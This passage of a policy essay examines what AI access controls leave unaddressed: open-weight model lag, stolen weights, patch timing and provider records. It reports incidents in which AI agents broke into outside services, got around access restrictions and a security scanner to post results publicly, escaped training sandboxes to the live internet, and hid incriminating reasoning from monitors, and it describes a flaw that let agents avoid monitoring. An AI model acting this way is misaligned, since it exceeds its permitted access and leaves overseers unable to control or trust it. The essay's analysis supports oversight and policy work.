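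Regulators could collect most of these measures without seeing users' names. Providers could report totals and keep the documents themselves, and inspectors could check a random sample at the provider's office. In Europe, signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must already describe their safety measures and the limits of those measures in a report to the AI Office, which could ask for figures as well. Test accounts would take more preparation, because inspectors would need legal permission to apply under false identities and a way to tell the provider afterwards which accounts to close.

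## Which dangers do access controls leave untouched?

A provider could pass all these inspections and still leave a good deal of danger in place, because access controls don't affect other companies' models, the provider's own agents, or answers that a customer already has.

### Other models a refused user can turn to

The nearest substitute is usually another company's model. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 155 and 159 on an index of overall capability from Epoch AI, a research institute. The uncertainty in GPT-5.5's score alone is wider than that range. Someone whom Anthropic bans could be using a similarly capable model the same day, if another company accepts them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, but this may not help them recognise someone who wants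 malware.

A user refused by all the leading companies could still download an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Epoch's research page, *Open-weight models*, also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

Four months may understate the gap. Epoch compares the 8-point difference to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from the first to the second. The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 151.6, but its margin of error runs from about 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost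 a factor of two. It adds that the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers sometimes run Chinese models through outside hosts that serve them badly.

The lag on hacking skills matters most for programs like Daybreak. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and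 the networks had no active defenders.

Epoch's own estimate of the gap in cyber skills, published in October and based on the newer GLM-5.3, is 6 to 7 months. The gap is larger on the hardest tasks. AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, evaluated the open-weight Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

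Cost isn't a great obstacle either. AISI paid about $85 for one long run on the simulated network with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

### What a restriction buys

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and still limits the model's help with hacking to vetted organizations. This table shows when an open-weight model would match Astra under each estimate of how far open-weight models lag.

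| Estimate | Lag | Open-weight match for Astra | Time left at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across many skills | 4 months | Early January 2027 | About five weeks |
| Cyber tasks, July estimate | 4 to 7 months | Early January to early April 2027 | Five weeks to four months |
| Cyber tasks, October estimate | 6 to 7 months | Early March to early April 2027 | Three to four months |
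| Average across many skills, if benchmarks understate it by half | 8 months | Early May 2027 | About five months |

Any of these dates could be wrong. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest AISI had seen.

If an equally capable model becomes available without restrictions four months after release, a restriction that starts on release day delays access to that level of capability by four months. Revoking an account three months after release keeps its owner from that capability for only one more month. If another company already sells an equally capable model to anyone, a restriction causes no delay.

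The models available to a banned user keep improving, however. By the time an open-weight model matches Astra, OpenAI will probably have released something stronger, so the user remains about four months behind. That lag matters when attackers compete with defenders who have the newest model. It matters much less to a hospital whose server has had the same flaw for years, because an attacker needs only a model good enough to exploit that flaw. Once an open-weight model can do that, providers can't prevent the attack by refusing to help.

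Open-weight models also have an advantage over hosted ones, which the provider can withdraw. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have been affected when Anthropic withdrew Fable in June.

### When no customer is involved

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). No customer had asked for this, so OpenAI could not have prevented it by checking customers' identities, capping their usage or revoking their accounts.

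OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published a month later, acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. A developer therefore needs something like access controls for its own models and staff.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post some results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model got around restrictions on outside access and posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the instructions for a public benchmark had asked. OpenAI then paused internal access to the model.

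Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows everything the model does in a session, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something OpenAI would not have approved. Investigators of abusive accounts face the same problem when a customer splits an attack into harmless-looking requests. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished.

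OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

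By 20 July, several weeks after limited internal access to one model resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. That observation did not cover the environment from which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that month.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold. When it released Astra in September, OpenAI said it had also limited its own use of such models by isolating them more strictly, encrypting saved copies, monitoring everything they did, and requiring them to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also less likely to reveal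 incriminating information in the written reasoning that monitors read, so part of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour the monitors missed.

### The September pause

These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web during training reached the live internet and a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

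OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, after 11 days, and resumed both training and internal use, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and OpenAI's configuration mistakes. OpenAI fixed what they found and said there had been no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

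OpenAI also barred its models from the internet during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is blunter than the monitor but doesn't depend on inferring the model's intentions. OpenAI can't extend the ban to customers, many of whom pay for a model that can browse the web.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported flaws that a pilot review had found earlier in the year. Agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

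An internal pause is also easier to order than a cut in customers' access. OpenAI bore most of the burden itself and didn't have to identify users. But it had to find its own mistakes, and the agents' success shows that it had missed many.

### What nobody can take back

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that its long-running model had made. By then, several people working on the same benchmark, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, had read it. Six later record-setting entries cited the post. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which built on the OpenAI model's discovery while another company was testing it on the benchmark.

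Closing a customer's account does not remove answers the model has already given. If the customer has posted a faster way to train a small model online, the post stays up, which is harmless. But working attack code would stay up too. A ban also can't delete answers saved on the customer's own computer.

Copied weights, the numbers that make up a model, are a worse danger than copied answers because they can be used to produce new answers indefinitely. AISI notes that people can remove the safeguards from published weights. Someone who stole a model's weights could do the same, and the copy would still run after the provider had closed every account. Encrypting saved copies makes theft harder, but it doesn't help once a thief has a readable copy.

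A stolen model loses some of its value over time. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a thief who takes the model on release day gets the capability that much earlier than everyone else. The theft therefore does most of its extra damage in the first months, when vetted defenders are supposed to have their advantage. A distilled copy has only part of the original's ability, but the provider can't recall it either.

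### Does a delay help?

The usual reply is that controls can be worth having even if they only delay misuse. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Software flaws are a good test of whether such a delay is worthwhile.

The best results come from Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with a total of about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to both better models and better techniques for directing them, so the restricted model was only part of the reason. Opus 4.6, an ordinary model, had already found 22 flaws in Firefox in February, 14 of them high-severity, and Mozilla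 sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." This is plausible for Firefox, since Mozilla writes the software, has a security team and can update most copies quickly.

Many other defenders are slower. A flaw must be found and a fix written, shipped and installed before the lag ends. Suppose a browser maker needs 30 days to find and fix a flaw and 14 to ship the update, and most users install it within another 14. That takes 58 days, well within a four-month lag. Now suppose the maker of a hospital's scanner software needs 90 days to find, fix and ship, and the hospital installs updates twice a year. An update waits three months on average, so the flaw stays open for about 180 days, which is too long if the lag is four months but just short enough if it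 is seven.

The delay helps less than that calculation suggests, because attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches, and eight full attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows. Anthropic's public models could also build some when the company switched off their safeguards. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases before users could install the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

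The lag protects users from a flaw mainly while the fix is still secret. Once the fix is public, attackers can use a weaker model, and users' safety depends on how soon they get the update. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, to protect people who update late. But Firefox's source code is public, so hiding the report doesn't hide the fix.

Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software, had a longer gap. Its maintainers fixed the cause of a serious flaw in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version then. OpenAI's agents came across the flaw while testing the company's defences after the September escape. For those months, anyone could read the fix while programs that relied on the released version were still exposed.

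The case for delay is weaker in biology, where defences such as vaccines arrive more slowly. AISI's figures also cover only cyber skills, and AISI warns against applying them to other fields, so they don't show how long restricting access to biology skills would delay misuse.

### What records are good for

Hosting a model also leaves records, which can help after a control has failed. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been reviewing what its agents did and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to the agents. It could do this because the agents ran on systems it controls. If someone had attacked the same organisations with an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer would have had records to review.

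The records may be incomplete, since the flaw that METR and Redwood found could have hidden hundreds of actions. They may also deter people more than they deter models, since there is little reason to expect an agent to fear being caught. OpenAI's long-running model explained in its comments that it was getting around a security scanner.

Even a late warning is useful to the organisations themselves. A hospital that learns of a break-in can replace its passwords and search for hidden accounts, but it may have no reason to look until someone tells it.
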